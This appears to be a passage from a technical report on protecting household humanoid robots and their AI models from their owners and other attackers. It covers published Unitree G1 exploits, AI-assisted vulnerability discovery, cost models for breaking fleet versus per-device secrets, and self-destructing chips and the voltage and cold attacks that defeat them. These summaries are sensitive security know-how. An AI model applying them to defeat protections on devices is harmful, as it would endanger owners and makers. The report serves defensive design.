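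Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That answer is defensible for a cloud company, since guards and locked cages keep strangers away from the servers. A robot maker can't rely on such barriers, because its customers keep the hardware at home.

These teams attacked servers, not robots. Many robot computers have their memory soldered to the board instead of on plug-in modules, so an attacker would need more skill to insert an interposer and might ruin the board. The attackers also controlled the servers' operating systems, and secure boot would make that control harder to gain on a robot. But the equipment cost less than $1,000, a small fraction of the price of a $20,000 humanoid. A maker would be wise to store the device secret in a part of the processor that never writes it to outside memory, and to assume that a determined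 owner can eventually read the model's weights.

### The Unitree G1 in practice

Surve and colleagues collected 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences from published research, but most of those studies examined one weakness at a time, such as a blinded camera. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argued that only work on real machines would reveal the flaws that matter, and took apart a Unitree G1, a humanoid already on the market.

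The G1's electronics are not visible from outside. The chest plate provides the main access to the central computer and power supply, and it also covers a circuit board that connects to the motors and sensors. The assessment found accessible internal interfaces, limited secure boot, and no hardware security module (a separate chip for storing keys).

Unitree tried to protect the robot's configuration files with two layers of its own encryption. One layer used a fixed key that was the same in every robot, so it gave no protection once anyone had extracted the key. The other scrambled the data with a number that could take about 4.3 billion values. A program testing a million a second would try them all in about 72 minutes.

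Mayoral-Vilches also found that the robot sent sound, images and data about its movements to outside servers without asking its owner. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he said in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The transmissions complicate the case for locking the computer, because an owner may have to break the maker's protections to stop them.

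In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching. Both gave an attacker access to the computer that runs the motors, the camera and the speakers. One required being on the same network as the robot, and the other required only being within Bluetooth range. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots.

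The Bluetooth attack depended on the missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud. A nearby device could ask the robot for its key without pairing. The robot encrypted the key so that only Unitree's servers could decrypt it, but they did so for anyone with a Unitree account. With the key, Laflamme could make the robot join his own Wi-Fi network, and a flaw in the robot's Bluetooth software then gave him control. One hacked G1 could pass the attack to another, though he tested this only with two robots in one room. Security Affairs quotes his warning that an intruder could replace the on-board AI models or disable collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds.

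Unitree fixed the server in July 2026, so it now checks who owns the robot. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed the flaws (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Modern Robotics later reported that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not tested it. He says the flaws affect hardware version 1.0 with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists every version up to 1.5.2 as affected and rates the severity of the Bluetooth flaw 7.7 out of 10.

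The server fix keeps out strangers but not owners. According to The Hacker News, an attacker has needed either the key itself or an account linked to the robot since July. The owner has such an account, and can keep the old firmware and still use the attack to remove the robot's limits. To prevent this, Unitree would have to refuse service to robots with outdated firmware, which would only affect owners who need the service.

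### AI tools and the skill an attacker needs

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1. AI tools may make such work much faster and let people with less training do it. In a 2026 study, Mayoral-Vilches of the Spanish security company Alias Robotics and his colleagues gave an AI agent access to a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner, and told it only the name of each product. IOActive, which took part in the study, counts 38 flaws, 16 of them critical.

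In the lawnmower, the agent found a login that was the same for every robot of that model. It used this login to reach the maker's message server, listed 267 connected lawnmowers and confirmed that it could command any of them. IOActive estimates that a team would have needed days to work this out in 2017. The exoskeleton accepted 177 commands over Bluetooth from up to 70 metres away without any login, including some that controlled its motors.

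These were easy targets, since none of the three had even basic protections. Both companies sell security services. People also guided the agent and stepped in when its tests reached the makers' cloud servers. The study is good evidence that AI can quickly find security holes that a maker left open, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can extract a key from a well-designed chip.

Anthropic set harder problems in its tests, which included the review of Caliptra. It gave AI models the source code of widely used programs and asked them to find 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules. Help Net Security reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models may have remembered some of the bugs, because they recognised most of those disclosed before 2025. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised,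 the three models found zero, one and five respectively. This improvement is smaller but still large for models of the same family.

Makers can use the same tools, and they have the source code, which attackers often lack. They gain most from using the tools before the robots ship, when they can remove flaws at little cost. After the sale, a maker has to install each repair on every robot, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Flaws found by outsiders help a maker only if it acts on their reports. Hypershell, the maker of the exoskeleton, told the researchers that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports.

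### What a break costs per robot

Since a determined owner can probably break any of these protections, a maker also has to consider how cheaply others could repeat the break. Let F be the one-off cost of the research, n the number of robots attacked and c the cost of applying the result to each one. Then

cost per robot = F/n + c.

Suppose the research costs $200,000, and let c be the cost of attacking each further robot. If every robot holds the same fleet secret, each further attack might need only a cable and a few minutes, so let c be $20. If each robot has its own device secret, somebody has to open every robot and extract its secret with laboratory equipment, sometimes ruining a board, so let c be $1,500.

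| Robots attacked (n) | Fleet secret (c = $20) | Device secrets (c = $1,500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,020 | $201,500 |
| 100 | $2,020 | $3,500 |
| 10,000 | $40 | $1,520 |
| 100,000 | $22 | $1,502 |

Device secrets make an attack on 10,000 robots 38 times as expensive, but attacking a single robot costs almost the same under either design. A rival that wants the model's weights needs only one robot, because the weights are usually identical in all of them, so encrypting them under a different key in each robot would barely slow the rival down.

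The model also gives the number of customers that somebody selling the break would need. If owners will pay a price v to be free of the limits, the seller makes a profit only when v is greater than c and

n > F / (v − c).

At $500 a robot, a seller who has extracted a fleet secret needs 417 customers to break even. A seller facing device secrets loses $1,000 on every robot, because each one costs $1,500 to open. If AI tools cut the research cost to $20,000, the first seller would need only 42 customers, while the second would still lose $1,000 on each robot. The case for device secrets therefore becomes stronger as AI improves, because AI lowers F but does much less to reduce the cost of opening a robot and working on its circuit board.

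But c is the cost of the cheapest route, which may not involve the key in the chip. Unitree's cloud would return the key of a particular G1 to anyone with an account, so an attacker could get each key with one request to a server. A software flaw that every robot shares also makes c low. If an owner can remove the limits by running a downloaded program, c is close to zero however well the chip protects the key.

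A maker can keep c high by closing the debug ports, fixing shared flaws quickly and making its servers verify who is sending each request. Even so, device secrets do little to stop someone who needs only one robot, such as a person who wants to hurt somebody at home. If that person buys a finished method, others have already paid for the research.

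## Self-destructing chips and their limits

An owner who opens a robot to extract its device secret can usually spend months on it and start again after each mistake. A self-destructing chip should end the attempt at the first mistake. When its sensors detect someone opening or probing it, the chip erases its keys or damages its own circuits. Payment terminals already erase their keys this way, and military researchers have built chips that shatter. In a household robot, though, a fall or a cold garage might also trigger the sensors.

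### Sensing, deciding and destroying

A self-destructing chip works only if a sensor registers the interference, a circuit decides whether the reading means an attack, and another destroys the secret before the attacker can read it. Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *NonSense*, argue that an alarm alone is no protection, because an attacker may still stop the chip from acting on it.

The sensor needs very little power but needs it constantly, even when the robot is switched off. A sensor that draws 10 microwatts could run for about seven and a half years on a coin cell that stores 2,400 joules, if the cell lost no charge by itself. The decision takes an instant and is often a comparison of one number with a threshold.

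Destruction can take almost no energy or a great deal. If the key sits in memory that needs constant power, the chip can erase it by cutting that power. Damaging circuits takes a sudden burst of energy, which a coin cell delivers too slowly, so designers store it beforehand in a capacitor. A capacitor of capacitance C at voltage V holds

E = ½ C V².

A 1,000-microfarad capacitor at 12 volts holds 0.072 joules. That energy would warm a gram of silicon by about a tenth of a degree, so the designer has to concentrate it on a few tiny parts that the chip cannot work without.

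### Meshes and sealed enclosures

The simplest tamper sensor is a switch under the lid. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a certified security module with a hard metal case, a removable cover and an internal switch that triggers erasure. A switch is cheap, but it does not detect a hole made in another side of the case.

Better enclosures have a mesh, a long thin conductor that winds back and forth through all the walls. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts or shifts the conductor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on protecting AI chips, suggests adding sensors for voltage disturbances, lasers, radiation, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. Each sensor should be able to trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker can't disable them all at a single point.

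Radio sensing can monitor a whole computer instead of one small module. *Anti-Tamper Radio* proposes sending a signal through the inside of the case and measuring how it arrives, because a probe pushed through a ventilation slot changes the reflections. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) builds on an earlier demonstration in a running server and adds a surface whose reflections the system can vary. Unlike a server in a rack, a walking robot has swinging cables and vibrating parts, and the sensor would have to distinguish their effect on the signal from that of a needle.

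An enclosure can also help generate the key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a key from random manufacturing differences, usually in its own transistors. An enclosure PUF uses differences in the enclosure's walls, which the chip measures at start-up to compute the key. If someone has drilled through a wall, the measurements no longer produce the right key and the chip can't decrypt its data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that this works without a battery, because the chip doesn't have to detect the drilling as it happens. Once the chip is running, the same circuit can monitor the walls and delete the key if they change. Deriving the key may take seconds, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, while active sensors respond in about a millisecond, so the PUF and the sensors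 work best together.

A maker has to decide how much of the robot's hardware to enclose. An enclosure around the entire on-board computer needs openings for cooling and for the cables to the cameras and motors, and it prevents repairers from replacing a faulty memory chip. An enclosure around a single key chip is easier to build and cheaper to replace, but an attacker can inspect any data that leaves the chip.

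### Zeroisation and FIPS 140-3

Most commercial devices respond to tampering with zeroisation, the deliberate erasure of their keys. Despite the name, some designs write random values instead of zeros. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) explains that the power a chip uses while it clears a memory cell can reveal something about the old contents.

FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels of physical security. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide to meeting the standard with one of the company's processors, summarises them:

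| Level | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Signs of tampering and a cover that hides the inside |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected secrets if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, with protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults |

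At Level 3, the maker can either build in protection against abnormal temperature and voltage or test how the device behaves under them. At Level 4, the maker must build in the protection.

The difference between the top two levels matters for a robot in private hands, because its owner can cut through a wall instead of opening the lid. Slides from ICMC, a conference on cryptographic modules, note that the test for hard coatings under FIPS 140-2, the standard's previous version, excluded milling, drilling and grinding, all of which an owner with a workshop could use. Even Level 4 does not guarantee detection. The older wording, reproduced in DataLocker's *FIPS 140-2 Levels Explained*, said the device had "a very high probability" of detecting penetration from any direction, but gave no figure.

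*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted only four products at the top level in 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. It found no public account of anyone breaking them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. However, a successful attack might never become public, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and academics publish little about attacking these products.

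### Enclosures for AI chips

Much of the recent work on tamper response concerns data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which seals each AI chip into an enclosure with a second processor. This processor checks whether the chip's owner is following agreed rules, such as those in an arms-control treaty. Tampering with the enclosure wipes the secrets on both chips and can also blow many microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the AI chip.

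*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the companion report on the hardware, compares three ways of destroying the chip:

- A capacitor releases a surge of voltage into vital parts. Engineers could add this to an existing design.
- Antifuses, tiny links that start out disconnected, close permanently under a high voltage. With thousands or millions of them throughout the chip, closing them would make it inoperable, but the chip's designers have to include them from the start.
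- Nanothermite, a material that reacts in a burst of intense heat, burns the chip from its surface. The report calls this option more experimental.

A household robot's computer would be easier to cool inside a tamper-resistant enclosure than the largest AI chips, which give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The Jetson AGX Thor, a typical robot computer, uses at most 130 watts. But nanothermite is hard to recommend for a robot that carries a large lithium battery inside a home, because of the fire risk.

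A data centre also has other defences. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI models from theft, calls for entrances that admit one person at a time and for rooms and racks shielded against radio emissions, in addition to chips that resist physical attack. A tamper sensor in a data centre needs only to delay an intruder until a guard arrives, while one in a robot in its owner's garage has to stop the intruder without help.

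Data centres also benefit from replacing their chips often. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes a life of about three years for AI chips and notes that such quick replacement limits the damage from any successful attack. Customers will probably expect a $20,000 robot to last much longer.

### DARPA's vanishing electronics

The idea of a chip that physically disappears owes much to DARPA, the US military's research agency. In January 2013 it announced the Vanishing Programmable Resources programme (VAPR) in *This Web Feature Will Disappear in 5 Seconds* (2013). Cheap radios and sensors were piling up on battlefields, where an enemy could collect them for reuse or study. According to the programme page, *Vanishing Programmable Resources*, DARPA wanted electronics that performed about as well as commercial ones but could vanish on command or when their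 surroundings changed.

DARPA set aside about $18 million (Hackett, *Xerox Has Made Disintegrating Computer Chips*, 2015). Honeywell received $2.5 million to develop parts that decompose (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Honeywell to investigate transient electronic components able to decompose on demand*, 2013), and BAE Systems received $4.5 million (Nextgov, *Pentagon Wants To Vaporize Battlefield Widgets on Command*, 2014). IBM was awarded $3.45 million for a glass base that would shatter when an attached fuse received a radio signal (Smithsonian Magazine, *This Chip Will Self Destruct (If DARPA Can Get It To)*).

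The best-known result came from PARC, Xerox's research laboratory, which received about $2 million. Its engineers built a chip on Gorilla Glass, the tough glass used in phone screens, and treated the glass to hold a large amount of mechanical stress. The outer layers of such glass are compressed while the core is stretched, and the two forces balance until a crack reaches the core. The stress already in the glass then drives the crack through the whole sheet, so the trigger can be small.

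The Register's *This new new chip will self-destruct in less than 10 seconds* describes a demonstration of a self-destructing chip at a DARPA event in St Louis in 2015. A laser hit a light sensor on the chip, the sensor let a small current through a resistor, and the heat shattered the chip's glass base and the circuit on it into thousands of pieces. PARC suggested using the chip to store encryption keys. The demonstration showed only that the chip could be destroyed on command, which is easier than making a chip that detects tampering and destroys itself in response.

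DARPA's announcement of October 2015, carried by I-Connect007, lists the shattering glass among the programme's successes, along with small plastic panels that turned from solid to gas. DARPA followed this with ICARUS, a programme for unpowered aircraft that would deliver medical supplies and then vanish. PARC had also hoped for civilian uses, but no consumer device with the glass seems to have reached the market.

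### The Vermont PUF

In February 2024, Eric Hunt-Schroeder of the chip company Marvell and the University of Vermont presented a way to destroy a key without destroying the whole chip. *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, 2024) describes a test chip with a PUF and two ways to ruin the transistors and wires that produce its key.

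Harper's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* explains that both methods raise the voltage. One forces so much current through the wires that it carries metal atoms away and leaves gaps. This process, called electromigration, normally wears chips out over years. The other applies 2.5 volts to transistors made for less than 1 volt. The excess voltage creates a conducting path through the oxide, a very thin insulating layer in each transistor. After either kind of damage, the PUF no longer produces its old key, so the chip can't decrypt its data or prove its identity.

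The design's bit error rate of 3.48 in 100,000 matters for honest users. If each bit is misread at that rate, a 256-bit key will contain at least one error in about 0.9% of readings. Without error correction, a robot that restarted once a day would misread its key about three times a year.

In October 2024, the Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported that the team had applied for a patent, that Marvell was paying for the research, and that nobody yet knew how or when the technology would reach the market. The researchers imagined a code that an owner could enter before recycling a laptop, or a chip that reacted to tampering with its metal case. Hunt-Schroeder's post on Marvell's blog that year, *Self-Destructing Encryption Keys and Static and Dynamic Entropy in One Chip*, described a newer design that can discard a compromised key and generate another from the same circuit. This design may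 be more useful for a robot, because the chip survives a false alarm.

### Attacks that the sensors miss

Mitard and colleagues showed how an attacker can get past both the sensors and the erasure. They worked on two AMD FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can rearrange after manufacture. When they lowered the supply voltage fast enough, the transistors stopped switching, but the memory cells kept their contents. The chip's clock also stopped, so the erasing circuit, which depended on it, could not run. Some sensors missed the change, and others raised an alarm that triggered no response. The researchers then read secret bits from the stopped chip with a laser microscope and, in a separate test, by measuring how its power supply reflected radio-frequency signals.

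This requires possession of the chip, control of its power supply and the kind of equipment chipmakers use to find defects. The team also used boards built for experiments, which make the power supply easy to reach. A hobbyist working at home is unlikely to manage it, but a rival company could rent a suitable laboratory.

Designers have responded with circuits that can erase data without a clock. *Chypothermia* (2026) then showed that extreme cold can also stop a clock while data remain in memory. Cetin and colleagues report that cooling disrupted the timing of a detector meant to catch the voltage attack. Small heaters on the chip reduced the problem, but they need extra power, which a robot in storage may not have.

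Sensors also drift as they age. Cetin and colleagues ran an AMD chip at 85 °C and 20% above its normal voltage for 535 hours to age it quickly. The reading from one sensor, which measures how far a signal travels through a chain of circuits in a fixed time, fell from 58.0 to 32.4. Another sensor, based on how fast a ring of circuits oscillates, drifted by only 2.6%. An alarm set close to the first sensor's original reading would make old robots erase their keys without any tampering, but one that allows for a 44% drop would also let an attacker cause a drop of that size undetected. Most of the drift came early, so a maker could age the chips before setting the thresholds, but the harsh test conditions make it difficult to convert test hours into years of home use.

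The chip's built-in thermometer also failed. Its reading rose by six degrees in the first 14 hours, although the team took every measurement in a chamber at 25 °C. At the 36-hour check, it was returning a code that corresponds to absolute zero (−273.15 °C), and it still did so at 237 hours. The failure didn't trigger an alarm. Cetin and colleagues couldn't tell what had broken, but they recommend a separate check that each sensor's readings are still plausible.

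Commercial products have failed as well. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* cites researchers who used fine needles to defeat the tamper detection of electronic payment systems. These systems are much smaller and simpler than a humanoid robot, and manufacturers designed them to protect money even when strangers handle the devices.

### When the power is off

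A chip without power cannot measure a mesh or charge a capacitor. The Vermont PUF needs a power source for its 2.5 volts, and even PARC's glass, which stores the energy to shatter, needs a small current to start the crack. An attacker may therefore prefer to wait until the backup battery is flat.

A designer can instead keep the key in memory that loses its contents without power. A dead battery or a year in storage then erases the key, even if nobody has tampered with the robot. Cold also weakens the protection, because memory cells hold their contents for longer at low temperatures.

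Some protections need no power, including enclosure PUFs and chips that break when someone tampers with them. *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*, by Freifeld and Chaparala, describes tiny chips designed for a DARPA programme against counterfeit parts. A pattern of trenches etched into the back of each chip leaves the silicon only 3 micrometres thick in places. The chip survives normal assembly and use, but should crack or stop working properly when someone tries to open it or move it to another part. The main difficulty in a robot would be making a chip that breaks under a tool but survives a fall down the stairs.

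The same team built a sensor that records tampering while the power is off. It stores electric charge on an isolated piece of the chip, and heat or X-rays make some of it leak away. A dose of about 700 rads had roughly the same effect as 90 seconds above 200 °C. X-ray scans of chips typically use around 20,000 rads, so a scan should leave a clear mark. When the power returns, the chip could measure the remaining charge and not start if too much has leaked away. These are the developers' own results, and they add that a metal lid 0.25 mm thick would have completely blocked the X-rays in their test.

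### What destruction leaves behind

Erasing a key doesn't stop an attacker who has already copied it. The copy doesn't have to come from a robot. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a design in which a chip cannot run without encrypted firmware, and warns that one rogue employee could unlock every such chip by leaking the firmware. A robot's AI model has the same weakness, because the maker stores it on its own computers and sends it to a whole fleet.

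Physical destruction may also leave readable remains. Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues, at the research institute imec and KU Leuven in Belgium, tested this in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Oxide-Breakdown-Based PUF*. They examined a PUF that uses oxide breakdown to create the key, not the Vermont design. Each cell contains two identical transistors. A high voltage breaks the oxide of one at random, and which one breaks sets the bit to 0 or 1. The PUF's designers had claimed that broken and unbroken transistors look the same under an electron microscope.

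The team had a specialist company strip away the chip's metal layers and scan the transistors with an electron microscope. Broken transistors looked darker on average, but not reliably so. Comparing the two transistors within each cell worked much better, and a program that did this read 1,503 of 1,504 cells correctly. The program also flagged seven cells whose transistors looked too similar, including the one it had misread, which leaves an attacker with 2⁷ = 128 possible keys to try instead of 2¹⁵⁰⁴.

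This result came from one sample, made with 28-nanometre technology, and the method requires metal contacts on the transistors being examined. It also destroys the chip, although an attacker who has the key may no longer need it. The result matters for self-destruction because the Vermont PUF uses oxide breakdown to erase its key. A microscope might recover part of the old key if the surge breaks only some transistors and the bit each one held affects whether it breaks, but not if they all break alike. Only a test on destroyed chips can settle this, and none seems to have been published, so a cautious maker would run one before relying on this kind of erasure.

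Zeroisation leaves the circuits intact by design. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) discusses an IBM security processor whose shell wipes data and burns fuses in response to tampering, and notes that an attacker can still study the circuit afterwards.

The robot's body survives all of these methods, and its motors will work with another computer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres, so refitting valuable hardware can be done on an industrial scale.

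### How many destructions would be mistakes

Even a good sensor will mostly destroy honest customers' chips if attacks are rare. Suppose that a maker has sold a million robots and that one in 10,000 comes under physical attack each year, which makes 100 attacks. If the sensors detect 95% of them, they will rightly destroy 95 chips. If 0.1% of robots also trigger by mistake each year, perhaps after a fall or a night in an unheated van, about 1,000 more chips will be destroyed, and fewer than 9% of all the destructions will have been justified.

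Justified destructions would make up half of the total only if false triggers fell to 95 a year, or one per robot every 10,500 years. No test before the sale could confirm a rate that low, because 1,000 robots would have to run for more than a decade to produce one false trigger on average.

A second sensor can improve these numbers, depending on how the designer combines the two. If each detects 95% of attacks, triggers falsely in 0.1% of robots a year, and errs independently of the other, then:

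| Rule | Attacks detected, of 100 | False triggers a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors is enough | 99.75 | about 2,000 |
| Both sensors must agree | 90.25 | about 1 |

Requiring both sensors to agree is a worse trade than a thousandth of the false triggers for five missed attacks, because real sensors share causes of error. A hard fall shakes the mesh and the voltage supply at the same moment, so the true number of false triggers would be well above one. An attacker also has to deceive only one of the two sensors, and would choose the easier.

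The cost of each false trigger matters as much as how many occur. If each one ruins a $2,500 computer board, a thousand a year cost $2.5 million, or about $26,000 for each attack stopped. If each one erases a key that the maker can replace for $100, they cost $100,000, or about $1,050 for each attack stopped.

### An attacker with fifty robots

A 95% detection rate is also a poor measure of security against an attacker who can try again. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* calls this a basic problem of tamper protection and cites a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip used in many personal computers) that was successfully attacked despite its strong tamper-resistant features.

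If the chip stops each attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with n robots succeeds at least once with probability

P = 1 − qⁿ.

If the chip stops 95% of attempts (q = 0.95) and the attacker has 50 robots (n = 50), the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is P = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Fourteen robots are enough to give the attacker a better than even chance. To hold an attacker with 50 robots to a 5% chance, the chip would have to stop 99.9% of attempts.

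Fifty robots at $20,000 each cost $1 million, but an attacker who stops at the first success would use up between 18 and 19 on average, worth about $370,000. Using spare computer boards or robots with broken legs would lower the cost further. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is only roughly true. A method that fails for a fundamental reason will fail on all fifty robots, so the true chance of success is then lower than 92%. An attacker who learns from each ruined chip will do better than the formula suggests.

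If all the robots in a fleet share one secret, a single successful attack on a chip is enough to compromise the fleet. But if each robot has its own secret, 50 attempts yield the secrets of two or three robots, and the maker can block those robots once it finds out.

### Destruction in a moving robot

A tamper response should act within milliseconds, but a walking humanoid may need seconds to reach a safe stop. If the response destroys the processor that keeps the robot balanced, the robot and anything it is carrying will fall.

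False triggers make this more than a rare accident. An attacker will normally have the robot switched off on a bench, but an honest owner's robot may trigger at any hour. If it moves for four hours a day and false triggers are equally likely at all times, a sixth of the 1,000, or about 167 a year, will happen while the robot is moving, perhaps while it is carrying a pan of soup on the stairs. The real share is probably higher, because bumps and falls are likely to cause false triggers.

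The maker can avoid most of the danger by destroying only the key. While the robot is walking, its balancing program is already in working memory and doesn't need the key until the next restart. The chip could erase the key immediately and signal the rest of the computer to have the robot put down whatever it is carrying, stop and accept no new tasks. This works only if nothing needed for the stop depends on the erased key. For example, if the motor controllers accept only commands signed with that key, they need a separate way to authorise the stop.

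Such a design cannot disable the robot instantly. This does not help an attacker who wants the key, because the key is already gone. Destroying the chip would also be a poor way to stop someone using the robot as a weapon, since a 30-kilogram machine can injure a person if it collapses on them.

### Self-destruction as a weapon

A saboteur could exploit any mechanism that destroys a chip on command. The VAPR programme sought remote triggers because soldiers could not go back for radios left on a battlefield. In a fleet of household robots, a remote trigger would let one intruder permanently disable every machine, or demand a ransom for not doing so. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the tamper sensors and the destruct mechanism separate from the processor that communicates with the outside world, so that nobody can set them off remotely.

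A command for recycling, like the code the Vermont researchers imagined, needs the same care. The maker could require the owner to press a button inside the robot's casing as well as enter the code. An update should not be able to remove that requirement, because an intruder on the maker's servers could then remove it before triggering the command.

Self-destruction adds a serious new danger only when the same trigger works on many robots. Local sabotage is impossible to rule out, since a burglar or an angry former partner could set off the sensors with a drill or freezing spray. But they could also break the robot with a hammer, and they can reach only one robot at a time.

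### Small secrets that are cheap to lose

Tamper response in a robot is best used to protect a small device secret that the maker can replace, such as the key that proves the robot's identity to the server. An attacker who extracts this key can impersonate only that robot, and a failed attempt leaves the attacker without a working identity. If the robot can still stand up and do simple chores without the key, a false alarm means only a technician's visit or a few days of reduced functions for the owner.

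Self-destructing chips are also well suited to protecting the owner's private data, such as maps of the home and recordings of the family. These data differ from robot to robot, so an attacker who fails on one robot can't get the same data from another. A thief usually has a single robot and no laboratory, so a chip that stops 95% of attempts gives strong protection. The owner, who is the adversary in many other cases, has good reason to want this protection to work. However, the owner needs a backup somewhere else, because a false alarm would erase the only key to the data.

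Replacing lost keys gives attackers another chance. In the example of a million robots, about 1,095 owners a year would ask the maker for a new key, and 95 of them would have lost theirs while attacking the chip. Those 95 would say the robot had fallen over, just as the other owners would. If the maker issued new keys by telephone, the attackers could try again. Someone therefore has to inspect each robot first, and the maker has to include the inspection in the cost of a false alarm.

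## Replacing the robot's computer or its AI model

Secure boot, encrypted storage and tamper sensors protect only the robot's original computer, so an owner can get around them by connecting a different one. The battery powers any circuit connected to it, and the cameras send images to any computer that can read them. The owner of the imaginary household robot could remove the original computer and leave its keys intact.

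### An arm without its controller

In 2021, Mayoral-Vilches, Glera-Picón and colleagues took apart three industrial robots: the UR3 and UR3e, two generations of an arm from Universal Robots, and the MiR-100, a wheeled robot from Mobile Industrial Robots. They replaced the UR3e's entire controller with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist's computer, and a few extra electronic parts. The arm made only simple movements. The researchers discouraged using the set-up in production because removing the controller had also removed all the safety functions.

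Universal Robots changed the plug between the controller and the arm in its newer model, but the power and data lines still matched those of the older one. Two adapters, made from less than €20 of parts in total, let either controller run either arm.

Hobbyists have done something similar with a cheap robot lawnmower. OpenMower, an open-source project started by Clemens Elflein, keeps the mower's chassis, motors and battery and replaces its main circuit board. The owners wanted better navigation, and the new software made the mower more capable than it was when they bought it.

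### What the new computer needs

A humanoid is harder to take over than a lawnmower or an arm bolted to a table. The times below are rough estimates.

| Needed | Where an owner can get it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Nvidia launched the Jetson AGX Thor developer kit at $3,499 in August 2025 | Easy to buy, but it needs space, cooling and power |
| Motor commands | Documentation, or study of a working robot | Weeks to months for the first robot of a model, then perhaps a download |
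| Calibration | Measurements on each robot | Hours per robot |
| Balance control | Training in simulation | Months for an undocumented robot; unnecessary on a fixed base |
| VLA model | Free open-weight models | Easy to obtain, but it must learn the new body |
| Planner | A commercial service or an open-weight model | Easy |

Calibration gives the computer each joint's zero position and the direction each camera points. If the shoulder's zero is wrong by one degree, the hand at the end of a 60-centimetre arm misses by about a centimetre, which is enough to knock over a mug.

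Balance is the hardest part. Engineers usually train a balancing program in simulation, which requires knowing the mass of every limb, the strength of every motor and the friction in every joint. Unitree publishes training code for its G1, so an owner of that robot has a head start. If a robot's maker publishes nothing, somebody would have to measure all of this, and the robot would fall many times in the process. An owner who needs only the arms could avoid the problem by fixing the torso to a wheeled base.

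Many movement models are openly available. The 18 open VLA models that Xu and colleagues timed, chosen partly for their download counts, range from 0.45 billion to about 8 billion parameters. OpenVLA, an older open model, was trained on 970,000 demonstrations on real robots, according to *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026). None of these models would work well on an unfamiliar humanoid immediately, but an owner could record a few hours of data on it, the amount Google's on-device model needed to adapt to a new robot.

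If the development work for one robot model costs $200,000 and 1,000 owners split the cost, each pays $200 for development, $3,499 for the computer and perhaps $500 for ten hours of fitting and calibration, or about $4,200 in total. A lone owner would have to pay for all the development work or do it themselves. As with breaking a chip, most people could afford the replacement only after somebody else had published the development work.

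Competing robots limit how much a lock can achieve. Unitree launched the G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and a smaller humanoid, the R1, at $5,900 in 2025, and it sells more expensive versions of both for owners who want to program them. Someone who wants a humanoid without limits can buy one of those, so locking a $20,000 household robot mainly affects people who already own it or have stolen it.

### Motor controllers that obey only one computer

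A maker can make replacement harder by having the motor controllers check that commands come from the original computer. The computer and each motor controller share a secret key. For every command, the computer uses the key to calculate a short tag from the command and a running counter, and sends the tag with the command. The motor controller repeats the calculation and carries out the command only if the tags match. The counter stops anyone from reusing a recorded command. Engineers often call this signing, but a true digital signature needs no shared secret and would take longer to check.

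A robot with 23 motors that each receive 1,000 commands a second needs 23,000 tags a second, which a modern processor can calculate easily. If each tag is 32 bits long, a stranger's computer that sends one motor 1,000 guesses a second would need about 50 days on average to get one command accepted, and that command would apply for a thousandth of a second.

A new computer is then useless unless the owner also extracts the keys or replaces the motor controllers. If a compatible board costs $150, 23 of them add $3,450 and roughly double the cost of the hardware. Installing them at two hours a joint takes 46 hours, or longer if the maker has sealed the electronics inside the motor housing with resin. Each joint of each robot needs its own key, because otherwise a key extracted from one scrapped elbow would work in every joint of every robot.

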